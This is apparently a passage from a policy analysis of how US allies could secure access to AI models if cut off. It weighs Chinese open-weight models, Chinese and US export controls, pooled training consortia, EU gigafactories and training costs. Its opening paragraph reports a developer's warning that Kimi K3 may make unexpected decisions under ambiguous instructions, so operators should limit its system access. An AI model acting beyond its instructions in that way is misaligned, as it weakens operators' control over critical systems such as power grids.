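An ally that runs an open model would take on some of the risks that closed developers manage. Moonshot warns, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous. A grid operator should therefore limit which systems the model can access. Licences might also leave a defence ministry with a working model that it has no right to use. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed, and Meta's licence for its Llama models bars most military uses.

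### Pressure from Beijing and Washington

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreign use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The June order against Anthropic did almost the reverse, stopping that kind of foreign use.

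The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights 19 days later, so the proposal has not stopped open releases so far. But exporters would still need a licence, and Beijing could refuse one for a model it considered too valuable or too dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think China might change its approach if someone used its models to attack Chinese interests.

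A cut-off would not affect copies an ally already had, but those copies would become outdated. If Kimi K3.1 Pro were the last good open model, its users would be 15 months behind by December 2027.

In November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called the spread of Chinese open models among US companies a security risk. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). A Danish company that supplies the Pentagon might also have to comply. However, Mozilla reports that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

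US chip controls, including the November rule on remote access, could do more damage to the models that allies would turn to if they lost American ones. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips in overseas data centres. An extra six months between releases would add about three months to the average lag.

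### Building a model together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, is the fullest proposal for an independent model. It calls for a partnership in which "bridge powers" (mid-sized economies) pool their chips, researchers and data. It rejects reliance on open models, partly on the grounds that security agencies will probably press for an end to open releases once models become dangerous enough.

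The pressure has come, but a year later the releases continue. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as good at hacking as a model that the US government temporarily banned foreigners from using.

The argument for sharing the cost of training is stronger. Training costs the same however many people later use the model, so each new member lowers the others' share. Each country would still need chips to run the model.

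The blueprint forecasts that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the computers used for the 2028 run will cost $20.6 billion. The $6.6 billion run would cost less than $9 for each of the 760 million people in the allied countries counted earlier.

Training runs may be even cheaper than that. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. On H100s working at 40% of their top speed, the cost at $2.50 an hour would be

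$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \times \$2.50 \approx \$175 \text{ million}$$

But a developer spends far more on finding out what to train. Gan's figure is that 73% of compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. If that applies to Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill of $9.9 billion, the company was spending about $29 billion a year on compute for research, training, free users and its own staff. Matching that would cost the same 760 million people $38 each per year. They could afford it, but their governments have shown no sign of paying for it, and the cost is still rising.

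Money and chips would not be enough either. The blueprint itself notes that Meta appears to have struggled to reach the frontier despite abundant compute, partly because it had too few leading researchers.

The blueprint aims to "call home" researchers, since 87 of the 100 most cited come from or work in countries other than the US and China. That count includes people who left long ago for American companies, many of whom may not want to return. There is some evidence of a shift, though. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has fallen by 89% since 2017.

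Much of the computing power would come from the EU's planned AI gigafactories. The blueprint's November 2025 forecast was five by 2027, each with at least 100,000 specialised chips. A year later, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of plans for seven, at a cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*. That cost is less than Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its third-quarter rate.

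One gigafactory with 100,000 H100s could carry out a 10^26-operation training run in about a month. Seven would have 700,000 chips, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if each chip were as fast as Google's TPUv7. Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it quadruples its compute each year, it will have about 19 million by the end of 2027, twelve times as many as all seven gigafactories. Start-ups and scientists will also want to use the gigafactories.

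The gigafactories could therefore support a good model a few months behind the frontier, much as Moonshot has done with far less compute than the leading American companies. They could hardly support a research programme on the scale of Anthropic's. The timetable is also tight, because at the building speeds described earlier, a German data centre approved now would not reach full power until mid-2031. The partnership could rent chips until then, but the blueprint warns that relying on rented or foreign-owned chips would leave its members exposed.

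Its members would also have to trust one another. The blueprint proposes collective governance and guaranteed access. It compares the project to the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus, but neither has to release a competitive new product every few months. If France hosted the only copy of the weights, it could cut off Canada as the US cut off France. Giving every member a copy would prevent that but increase the risk of theft.

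In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025), AI policy researcher Haydn Belfield proposes that the US and its allies carry out frontier training runs together, with private companies taking part. Belfield argues that such a project could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than one led by a single state or by large technology companies.

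This plan is the most likely to produce a frontier model, because the US already has the chips and the developers. But it depends on American consent, so it is a poor fallback for an ally the US has just cut off. Belfield's partnership would protect allies only if they received their own copies of the weights, or at least a say over when members could lose access. Washington has little reason to grant either while American companies are ahead without allied money.

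### Which fallbacks give an ally bargaining power

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several layers of protection instead of one large project:

- negotiated guarantees of access to frontier models
- domestic control over inference, meaning the chips and staff to run a model
- open-weight models as a hedge
- capability pooled with neighbouring countries
- long-term development of talent
- basic cyber security, such as patching and sound passwords

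They think most countries cannot realistically keep pace with the leaders in training models, and they warn producer states that unreliable access could set off a "wasteful scramble" for sovereign AI. The case against building a rival model is strong as long as others release good ones for free. A consortium that spent $20 billion and ended up six months behind the leaders would have roughly what Ergo's users can download for free.

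That case weakens if free models stop being released. The supply currently depends on a few companies, especially in China, and each could keep its next model closed. A jointly owned model would then be valuable even if it were a year behind, as Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, would have been if the US had ever switched off GPS for Europe.

A fallback also has to be ready. Suppose a frontier model is worth F a day to an ally and its fallback is worth B. If a cut-off lasts D days and switching takes s of them, the loss is

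$$L = sF + (D - s)(F - B)$$

In a 19-day cut-off like that of Fable 5, with F at 100, a fallback worth 80 that is already running would limit the loss to 380. A fallback worth 90 that took ten days to set up would leave a loss of 1,090. For short interruptions, an ally would therefore gain more from rehearsing the switch than from improving the fallback model.

An ally with a good fallback can more easily refuse US demands for concessions on matters such as food safety standards, which Washington raised in the British talks. The fallback has much less effect on a developer that is short of chips, so the ally still needs reserved capacity or hosted data centres to secure access.

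The fallback model's country of origin also matters. The House chairs' report shows how much Chinese models worry some American politicians. An ally that could move its hospitals to China's Kimi within a week would give Washington a stronger reason to keep Claude available than one that could move them to France's Mistral. But the ally might lose security cooperation by making that threat, and it would rely on Beijing for the next version.

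A modest joint project could reduce that reliance. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer improves a finished base model, partly by having it practise tasks. The extra post-training was enough for the model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's networks.

If the licence allowed it, allied governments could do the same with Ergo, Large 4 or a Chinese model and specialise it in defending power grids and hospitals. They would need good engineers and perhaps part of one gigafactory. They would also keep a team able to improve a model if developers stopped releasing new open weights.
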